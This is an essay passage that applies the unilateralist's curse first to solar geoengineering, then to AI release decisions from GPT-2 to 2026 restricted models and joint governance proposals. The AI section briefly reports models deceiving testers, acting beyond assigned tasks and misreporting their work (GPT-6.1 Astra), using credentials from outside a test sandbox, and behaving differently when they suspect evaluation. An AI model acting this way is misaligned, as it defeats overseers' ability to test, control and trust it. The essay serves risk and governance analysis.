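Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. According to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on how the technique might affect asset prices, Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years.

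Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of twenty nations could carry out solar geoengineering alone. In the standard case, that gives a 97% chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead with a harmful programme. Twenty seemed plausible at the time because the technique looked cheap enough. The World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) put the cost of offsetting about half of the warming up to then at $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

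### How many states could do it

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) counted the actors able to carry out one aggressive plan to cool the planet by 1°C by 2050 and maintain that cooling without interruption. They put the cost at tens of billions of dollars a year. The largest companies and richest people might be able to afford that, so factors other than cost narrow the list.

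Their first requirement is a fleet of aircraft that doesn't exist yet. The plan needs between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, which would take from just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft able to carry heavy loads to high altitudes. Wake Smith, one of the three, said in Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* that modified versions of existing planes would not do. Few companies could design a new one, and they depend so heavily on their governments that they would be unlikely to build it against a government's wishes. This rules out a billionaire acting alone and leaves ten states: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil.

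The count of ten states may be too high. Horton and colleagues list the leading makers of airframes and of engines separately, and only the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany appear on both lists. Britain and Japan are listed only for engines, and Canada, India and Brazil only for airframes. These last five states would have to develop the part they lack or buy it from a country that could refuse to sell.

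A state would also need air bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* explains that cooling only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt away from it. This requirement excludes few, if any, of the ten, because six already have such bases, India may be close enough to the equator, and the other three could probably negotiate access.

The last requirement is enough power to continue despite other countries' sanctions or threats of force. Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China have it. India, for instance, depends on China for the ingredients of the medicines it exports and on Russia for military spare parts, so the United States and China together could almost certainly stop an Indian programme.

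This is the weakest part of the count. It assumes that no third power catches up before 2050, and by some measures China is not yet comparable to the United States. In 2023 China spent about $269 billion on defence, compared with $916 billion for the United States and $109 billion for Russia.

One of the historical cases that Horton and colleagues use also suggests that superpowers can be slow to get other states to comply. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Horton and colleagues count this as a success because every other nuclear state eventually stopped too, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. At the pace of the 2050 plan, a state that continued geoengineering for eleven years, as France did with testing, would have cooled the planet by about half a degree.

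The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Harvard, November 2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. It adds less support than an independent source would, because Horton, who wrote the SRM360 article, also works at Harvard. *The Geoengineering Put* argues instead that low cost and ease of use make it feasible for a country to act alone. A country may be able to pay for a programme alone, but it is much less clear that it could build the aircraft and withstand the reaction.

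The next table shows how the choice of count affects the risk in the standard case. Governments that rely on the same few climate models are likely to share errors, so the last column shows the risk if half the error variance is common.

| Able actors | Who they are | Risk, independent errors | Risk, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Bostrom and colleagues' example | 97% | 65% |
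| 10 | States able to develop the aircraft | 82% | 54% |
| 5 | States with leading makers of both airframes and engines | 58% | 41% |
| 2 | States able to withstand strong opposition | 29% | 25% |

The 29% is the chance that at least one superpower wrongly favours cooling, which may not lead to deployment. If the two judge independently, there is a 2.5% chance that both wrongly favour it, a 27% chance that they disagree and a 71% chance that both oppose it. Horton and colleagues expect a programme to go ahead if both support it and to fail if both oppose it. They think nobody can predict what would happen if the two disagreed, but that the dispute could contribute to a war. So nearly all of the 29% is a risk of confrontation between two nuclear powers, which could do far more harm than the cooling itself.

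### Starting small

Horton and colleagues chose the 2050 plan because some influential commentators have discussed similar plans, though they don't think it is sensible. They accept that a smaller programme would change their answer. Each of the ten states could start one that measurably affected the whole stratosphere but was small enough for the state to deny doing significant harm abroad. The superpowers might not bother to stop it, and once it was under way, other governments might become more or less willing to accept a larger one.

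Other methods could lengthen the list. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* says that modified existing aircraft could release particles at lower altitudes over the Arctic and Antarctic. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), consider whether private groups could cool the planet with many small high-altitude balloons. This would be hard to organise on the necessary scale, but it wouldn't require any aircraft company's agreement.

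The number of actors able to carry out the initiative therefore depends on what counts as the initiative. Two is a reasonable estimate for cooling the planet by 1°C against strong opposition. Ten is more realistic for starting something that others would then have to respond to, and the risk for ten actors in the table is between 54% and 82%.

### A step that somebody has to keep taking

The model assumes that one mistake can't be undone, as when Austin released his rabbits. Solar geoengineering fits this assumption only loosely, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, says they usually stay there for 12 to 18 months, so most of the cooling would be gone within about two years of the last flight. A state that wanted to cool the planet for decades would have to keep flying throughout that time.

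That gives everyone else time to measure the effects, argue and apply pressure. The state can also correct itself. If it made a fresh, independent judgment of a harmful programme each year, it would have only a 16% chance of continuing after the first review. Real governments would do worse, partly because they would not want to admit a mistake.

Some of the harm would be permanent even if the cooling wasn't. Climate models suggest that the cooling could reduce rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa, and ending it would not undo the harm to people whose harvests had already failed.

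The longer a programme lasts, the harder it becomes to stop safely. The particles don't remove carbon dioxide, so the warming they hide builds up. Horton and Keith (2021), in *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon?*, list dangerously rapid warming after a sudden stop among the technique's main problems. Under the 2050 plan, a state that stopped after one year would release only about 0.05°C of hidden warming, but one that stopped after twenty years would release 1°C. If that 1°C came back over five years, the planet would warm more than eight times as fast as it does today. Phasing out the programme slowly enough to add only 0.25°C per decade would take forty years.

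Solar geoengineering is easy to undo at first and difficult to undo later, which is the opposite of what a government would want if the side effects took years to appear. Early on, the main worry is that one state starts when it shouldn't. Once the programme is masking a lot of warming, the worry is that the only operator stops because of a war or a change of government. Having several actors able to run the programme then helps, because any of them could resume the flights.

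### When countries want different temperatures

Countries could also end up with too much cooling without anyone making a mistake. Because cooling is cheap, the country that wants the most of it sets the level for everyone. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) calls this the free-driver problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem, in which countries leave others to pay for cutting emissions.

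The most eager actor decides, as in the unilateralist's curse, but this free driver need not have overestimated anything. A country with deadly summers could correctly judge that a degree of cooling would save many of its people, while knowing that it would harm a colder country.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the disagreement would remain if everyone had the same evidence. If it would, sharing data won't help much. Asking whether to act if all the others had looked and declined won't help much either, because a free driver already knows that the others want less cooling. The free driver and the others need to negotiate, compensate each other or agree on a voting rule.

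Weitzman proposed a supermajority vote because too much cooling and too little may not be equally bad. He called these type-I and type-II errors, borrowing the terms from statistics, but they don't imply that anyone has misjudged the facts. Suppose each country loses 1 for every tenth of a degree of cooling less than it wants, and 3 for every tenth more. If a share s of countries want another tenth, adding it helps each of them by 1 and hurts each of the others by 3. It is worth adding only if s is greater than 3 × (1 − s), so more than three quarters of countries must want it. In general, the required share is the harm from too much cooling divided by the sum of the harms from too much and too little.

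The following invented example has five countries, which want 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2°C of cooling.

| How they decide | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may cool the planet | None | 28 |
| Every country has to agree to each increase | 0.1°C | 23 |
| Three quarters have to agree | 0.3°C | 21 |
| A simple majority has to agree | 0.5°C | 27 |
| The country wanting most decides | 1.2°C | 96 |

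The free driver gains 12 compared with no cooling, but its choice makes the other four worse off by 80 in total. If too much cooling were no worse than too little, a simple majority would be the best rule. Weitzman's 2012 working paper states the general result that, in his model, the supermajority rule achieves the best outcome the countries could reach by cooperating.

The rule has practical problems that the model leaves out. Countries would have to agree on how much worse overcooling is, and those that want less cooling have a reason to exaggerate it. They would also have to decide whether a small country's vote counts as much as India's. And a free driver strong enough to act alone has little reason to accept the vote.

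Anna Lou Abatayo and co-authors tested free driving in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants played countries that did best at different levels of cooling, and each chose how much to contribute to a shared total. The groups cooled more than was best for them as a whole. In another version, players could also cancel out each other's cooling, which made things worse by causing heavy losses and leaving some players far behind others, particularly in the larger groups. Real governments can talk, trade and threaten in ways that laboratory participants cannot, but the experiment is good evidence that excessive cooling can happen even when no one misjudges its effects.

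The option of warming the planet back up need not end so badly. An LSE blog post describes a game-theory model in which countries first decide whether to sign a treaty and, if they don't, set their own levels of geoengineering. When countries could also counteract the cooling, the results ranged from an arms race to no geoengineering at all, depending on how closely they agreed about the best temperature.

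A free driver may not need to deploy solar geoengineering itself. *The Geoengineering Put* suggests that a credible threat to act alone could lead other countries to organise a joint programme first. They would gain some control over it, but they might also start earlier than they would otherwise have chosen.

States can have motives that have little to do with temperature. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous programme could signal a country's power, and that this would make larger programmes more likely. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, thinks governments and companies increasingly treat the technology as a way to gain a strategic advantage.

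Mistakes about rivals may matter too. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю* describes a negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London, in which researchers, military officers and former officials played the United States, China, companies and campaign groups. The talks broke down over reports of suspicious research flights and ended without an agreement. Some of the suspicions had no basis in the scenario, but the teams left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes. One exercise can't show how real governments would behave, but it illustrates an error that the original model doesn't include, in which a state goes ahead because it overestimates what others are doing rather than the benefits.

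No international body is ready to apply Weitzman's rule or any other. Green notes in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* that Switzerland campaigned unsuccessfully for the United Nations to regulate geoengineering and study its risks. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to examine the subject, then withdrew the proposal when members could not reach a consensus. The countries that objected blocked a joint study, but every state remained free to act alone.

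### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Two companies have moved faster than governments. Make Sunsets, an American startup, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" based on its own estimates of their effect. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company had $527,318 in cash, which it estimated would last 13 months. It made a small profit in October, but in November its revenue fell by about two thirds to $10,328. The company supplied these figures, and nobody has audited them.

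Make Sunsets' whole cash reserve would pay for about fourteen minutes of a programme that cost $20 billion a year, so the company is not an able actor if the initiative is cooling the planet. But it was able, alone, to make commercial balloon launches the first thing many people heard about solar geoengineering. One of its founders released balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, including any that scientists might have wanted to do there with permission.

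University researchers, by contrast, cancelled planned experiments in Britain and Sweden after civil society groups objected, according to bGlobal's *Блокиране на слънцето*. The scientists who consulted people beforehand didn't run their experiments, while a company that didn't ask went ahead. This is a bad way to select who works in the stratosphere, whether or not the cancelled experiments should have gone ahead.

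Stardust Solutions has much more money: it announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million, after an earlier $15 million. It is developing a sulphate-free particle because it considers sulphates toxic and damaging to the ozone layer. bGlobal reports that the company had tested its technology only indoors and hoped to begin outdoor experiments the following year. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says governments should not discover in ten years that they need the technology but the research is unfinished.

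Stardust describes itself as a supplier of tools and evidence to governments. Its paper *From Particles to Policy* (2026) calls deployment premature and says that governments' conditions for considering it have not yet been met. It also says that any large programme would most plausibly be jointly authorised, financed and overseen by several states.

These are much better terms than Make Sunsets offered Mexico, and they are consistent with Horton and colleagues' view that companies can't do this without a state. But they are only an expectation, which wouldn't stop the company from selling to one impatient government, and investors who have put in $75 million will presumably want a customer eventually. A successful product could also increase the number of states able to carry out solar geoengineering, by solving a problem that each would otherwise have to solve itself. PreventionWeb blames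 the lack of governance for letting private companies in, which seems right, since no public body has told either company what it may do.

### What a state, a company or a researcher could do

A government considering a solar geoengineering programme should begin by writing down what it expects cooling to do in each part of the world and, separately, how much it values those results. Other governments can then check the forecast for mistakes and negotiate over the values. If the government presented its values as science, the others would trust its forecast less.

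Forecasts of solar geoengineering's effects will be uncertain for now. Roberts says scientists still disagree by a factor of two about basic aerosol physics. If public research halved the spread of the states' errors, the risk from ten states able to act would fall from 82% to 21% in the standard case. Secret national programmes would improve each state's estimate more slowly and add to the kind of suspicion that ended the London exercise.

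If the government still favours cooling, it should find out why other states capable of it haven't acted. SRM360 argues that a state acting alone would face immediate and certain costs, such as sanctions, in return for uncertain benefits shared with the whole world. Restraint for that reason is weak evidence of whether cooling would do good. The United States and China had no official position on it when Horton and colleagues wrote, so their inaction was not a considered refusal either. The government would do better to ask scientists in several countries for separate written assessments.

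States that want to discourage others from acting alone could announce a joint response in advance, as SRM360 suggests. If the threat of penalties raised each state's action threshold from 0 to 1, the risk from ten states would again fall from 82% to 21%. The penalties should apply only to deploying without agreement, because penalizing research or arguments for deployment would suppress evidence that everyone needs. Delay also harms people who are already suffering from the heat.

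If a group of states did agree to begin, they should decide before the first flight how the programme would stop. While it is small, it could end automatically unless a supermajority renews it. Once it masks more than a few tenths of a degree of warming, an automatic end would be dangerous, so the default should become a slow reduction. At least two states should be able to keep the flights going, so that a crisis in one doesn't cause a sudden stop.

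A company in Stardust's position could turn its expectation into a contract to supply only a programme that several states have authorised. It could also let independent scientists test its particles. It should get permission from the country where it wants to release anything, even a small amount.

A small outdoor experiment poses almost no direct risk to the climate, so the curse gives a researcher little reason to abandon it. But the experiment does put other people's research at risk, as Mexico's reaction shows. The researcher should consult the people who live nearby, publish the plan and the results, and accept a refusal instead of moving the experiment to a country with looser rules.

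## Deciding whether to release an AI model

If a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone can copy, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model through a website or app can still refuse some requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Publishing weights by mistake is therefore like releasing Austin's rabbits, while a mistaken hosted release is closer to the first year of a solar geoengineering programme, whose effects end soon after the operator stops.

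Hosting doesn't make a release fully reversible. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Competitors can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes distillation as a threat the AI company Anthropic is trying to defend against.

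### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model but published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate someone in emails or flood social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI wanted time to study the risks between releases. It published the other three sizes in May, August and November.

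OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* says that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. If six groups had judged a harmful release (V* = −1) as the actors in the standard case do, there would have been a 65% chance that at least one of them released the model.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, nearly released his own copy of OpenAI's GPT-2. He trained it with free computing from Google, about 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros of his own. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish it on 1 July, explained his reasons at length and asked people to persuade him that he was wrong. According to his account, quoted in the forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour about the possible dangers but didn't convince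 him. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

Leahy changed his mind about the precedent that publishing would set much more than about GPT-2. He stood by most of what he had written, and thought perhaps most of the people who replied supported him. But he now expected somebody to build a truly dangerous model one day. By then, he argued, researchers should be used to delaying a release over safety concerns, and nobody should penalise them for it, even if the concerns turn out to be wrong. Publishing would have weakened that norm. He had left this harm out of his first estimate, and he would not have found it by averaging other people's opinions of GPT-2.

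Some commenters on the forum post suspected that attention from important people had swayed him. They also pointed out that his copy didn't work well, so withholding it was mostly symbolic. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) confirms that the copy worked poorly. On one test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy scored 109, although he thought the faults were easy to fix. His decision is therefore weak evidence that someone with a working copy would have held back.

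Leahy's procedure is still worth copying, because he announced his reasons and a planned release date in advance. One commenter thought he should have emailed OpenAI privately instead, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, went ahead with colleagues and published a full-size replica of GPT-2 (*OpenGPT-2*) between OpenAI's August release and its final one. The students had never worked on language models before, and they valued the computing at about $50,000. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. They had also asked GPT-2's developers about technical details several times, without success. After they published, Leahy's restraint could no longer keep a model of that size out of circulation.

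In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of the misuse OpenAI had feared, although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had been monitoring public forums, where it would not have seen what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The Brown replica was already available by then, so OpenAI's restraint can't fully explain why so little misuse appeared.

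People still disagree about whether OpenAI was too careful with GPT-2. In 2025 the company wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release, replied that releasing GPT-2 in steps and learning from each was the right approach (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He objected to demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back.

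In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, who thinks that harms forecast from a good understanding of the technology do eventually arrive, but that people have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. If he is right, estimates of a release's value vary widely, and it is better to proceed in steps small enough to correct. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, which is 1/2,500 of the Brown estimate, so withholding such a model can only delay others from having one.

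### Restricted releases in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, an ability that can help defenders repair programs and attackers break into them. According to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Anthropic shared the model only with security partners. RubicOnline reports that these partners included over 40 companies.

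Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* that ordinary customers got similar abilities on 9 June. Anthropic now releases each of these models in two forms, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Any paying customer can use Fable, but if it blocks a request about hacking or biology, a less capable model answers instead. Mythos, which lacks some of those blocks, is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

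Anthropic has since widened access in stages. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Business customers could use Mythos through a product that scans their code, without joining the programme for vetted organisations. On 30 November Anthropic extended Mythos to verified security teams in American government (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Anthropic could reverse any of these steps, although a company that has sold access will be reluctant to withdraw it.

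OpenAI similarly divided access in September to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk under its own safety framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Later that month OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive researchers in tests and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in some ways but still fell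 short in keeping to what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done.

### Who else could have released something equal

OpenAI did not face a unilateralist situation when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Only OpenAI had the model, and the faults were specific to it, so OpenAI could learn nothing about them from other developers' choices. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few customers want a model that misreports its work, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that a company would give up a profitable model to protect outsiders.

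The cyber decisions resemble the unilateralist's curse more closely, because the danger comes from an ability that several developers were about to have. Within months of Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model it considered critical. Anthropic's next tier of models was not far behind. In a test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

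Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that average held for the models Anthropic released in June, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model by about October. But the average describes general ability, and the gap may be wider or narrower for finding software flaws. A developer deciding what to withhold should measure the gap for the specific ability that makes the model dangerous.

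Honest error about the common good only partly explains developers' release decisions, because developers also compete for customers. A company may judge the risk correctly and still release a model because waiting would cost it revenue.

Profit also makes restraint harder to interpret. In 2019 some critics thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity, and in 2026 Anthropic sells a security product that runs on Mythos. So a rival that sees Anthropic restrict a model can't be sure how much the danger influenced the decision. The rival could reasonably ask for the test results behind the decision, which would be better evidence than the decision alone.

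### Whether someone else will do it anyway

Developers who want to release a model often argue that somebody else will soon release an equivalent one. Leahy came to use this argument himself. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to publish a model like GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* claims that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from OpenAI's paper, which showed how easy such a model was to build. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* quotes Leahy as saying that the trend would continue "whether we release a model or not".

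He was right that others would build such models, but how soon also matters. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its largest model about two months earlier. Meta, with more experienced staff, would have finished its replica only about two weeks earlier. Both figures are rough, with ranges of one to six months and one to six weeks. They suggest that openness helps small groups more than large ones, so its main effect may be to increase the number of groups able to build such models.

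Delaying release by a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose that defenders start making repairs today, and that harm builds up at a constant rate from the day of release until they finish. The table shows how much of the harm a developer prevents by waiting, even if a rival is certain to release an equivalent model later.

| Rival releases after | Repairs take 3 months | Repairs take 6 months | Repairs take 12 months |
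|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 months | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 9 months | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Defenders can start securing their software today only if the developer gives them early access to the model. According to Help Net Security, a Mozilla engineer described hardening Firefox with successive Claude models, each of which left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he said that Mythos 5.2 found bugs at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, so the repairs were far from finished.

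As with hazardous research, if a rival is going to release a model anyway, releasing first does less good as well as less harm. A release that would do more harm than good is therefore still a mistake, though a smaller one.

A better argument is that a careful developer that stops alone may lose its influence to careless ones, who then set the standards for everyone. Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

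The change concerns developing models rather than releasing them, but the same logic applies. The earlier arithmetic gives it some support, since complete restraint by one of five actors lowered the risk only from 58% to 50%. A problem arises if every developer adopts the same condition. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does, so none would pause even if all of them thought the danger was serious. Open models are about four months behind and closed rivals are probably closer, so a close race seems to be normal.

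A company could promise to pause if named competitors also pause. This would deal with the fear of losing the lead and still allow everyone to stop, but each company would need a way to check that the others had paused.

### The case for publishing weights

A company that offers access to its model only through its own servers can decide who may study the model and what they may look at. Some research, particularly on how a model works inside, requires the weights. EleutherAI argued that such research should happen before models become truly dangerous, and that researchers without much money should be able to take part. In a statement to the US Senate on the group's behalf, Biderman said its founders felt that the decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the model's limits and biases.

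This research could also make developers' later estimates more accurate. More accurate estimates can sharply reduce the risk of a harmful release, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Open weights have other benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that people can adapt a published model to languages that have too little text to train a new model. Users of open weights also don't depend on a company that may raise its prices or withdraw the model.

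EleutherAI's argument about misuse is less convincing. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to do more than 99% of the damage, and thought these actors could afford to build their own models anyway. That is plausible for states that want to produce propaganda, but much less so for criminals, who could never train a leading model themselves but could use a stolen or published one to attack hospitals and banks. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't prevent this by building a better filter.

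EleutherAI would not publish a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. It was willing to publish a model like GPT-3 because GPT-3 had already been in use without disaster. Developers of open models could adopt this as a general rule and publish weights only after hosted models of equal ability have been in wide use long enough for any serious harm to become apparent.

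Deciding how long to wait is the hard part. Four months may be enough to notice a wave of computer break-ins, but probably not a slower harm. The record also has to come from models with comparable safeguards. Fable's record provides little evidence about hacking with an unrestricted copy, because Fable blocks the relevant requests. A small group of vetted users would provide better evidence, although the group is less likely than the public to include criminals.

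### What the joint proposals would change

A joint remedy can help by pooling the actors' judgments, so that no single estimate decides, or by committing them to a shared decision, so that an actor who disagrees still holds back. The three main proposals of 2026 differ in how much they do each of these.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators be placed in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The arrangement combines the company's judgment with that of outsiders if the evaluators see the evidence early and can report what they find. It binds the company only if the evaluators' objection can stop a release.

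Giving an evaluator a veto would make the release of a harmful model much less likely. If a developer and its evaluator both have to approve a release, the chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model falls from 16% to 2.5% when their errors are independent, and to about 6% when they share half their error variance. The benefit also depends on how many developers take part. With five developers and independent errors, the risk that at least one releases a harmful model is 58% without evaluators, 43% if two of the five give an evaluator a veto, and 12% if all five do.

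A model that behaves differently when tested could mislead all its evaluators at once. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. In Anthropic's own tests, which placed models in a deliberately weakened enclosure, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A second evaluator running similar tests would have the same problem. Evaluators placed inside a company could also read records of how its staff use the model in ordinary work, and those records may be less affected.

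The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports an endorsement from Anthropic's corporate account, but found none from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or their companies.

The letter is not binding, and it pools judgment only loosely. Signatures show that concern is widespread, which may make it easier for a developer to admit its own concern. But people sign after seeing who else has signed, and a company's silence may have little to do with its view of the risk. Astral Codex Ten suspects that Hassabis's silence is political, since he has shown some sympathy for a slowdown in the past. A private survey asking each developer's senior researchers for a probability of serious harm would reveal more.

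**The White House accord.** On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an agreement on internal controls. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company is to have an external auditor and a board committee to oversee these controls. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

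The accord currently doesn't require companies to share their estimates or accept a common decision about a release. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company that overrates its model could pass the audit and release it. The signatories are all American, so the accord would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing the weights of an equally capable model a few months later. The accord could still become useful if the auditors applied one standard to all six companies and published any departure from it, because a company would then have more to lose by breaking its word.

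*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors could publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would deny them access next time. Developers could also let such a board decide when a dangerous ability may reach the public. If they accepted its majority vote, they would gain the protection of majority rule described earlier, though less of it if the board's members shared the same errors. Developers of open models would have to take part, as would governments able to enforce the board's decisions.

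Naming a contact at every developer would be easier than agreeing a treaty. A competitor, or a student with a working copy of a model, could then consult that person in confidence before publishing. In 2019 OpenAI found it hard to discuss unreleased models with other organisations, partly because it was unclear whom to approach.
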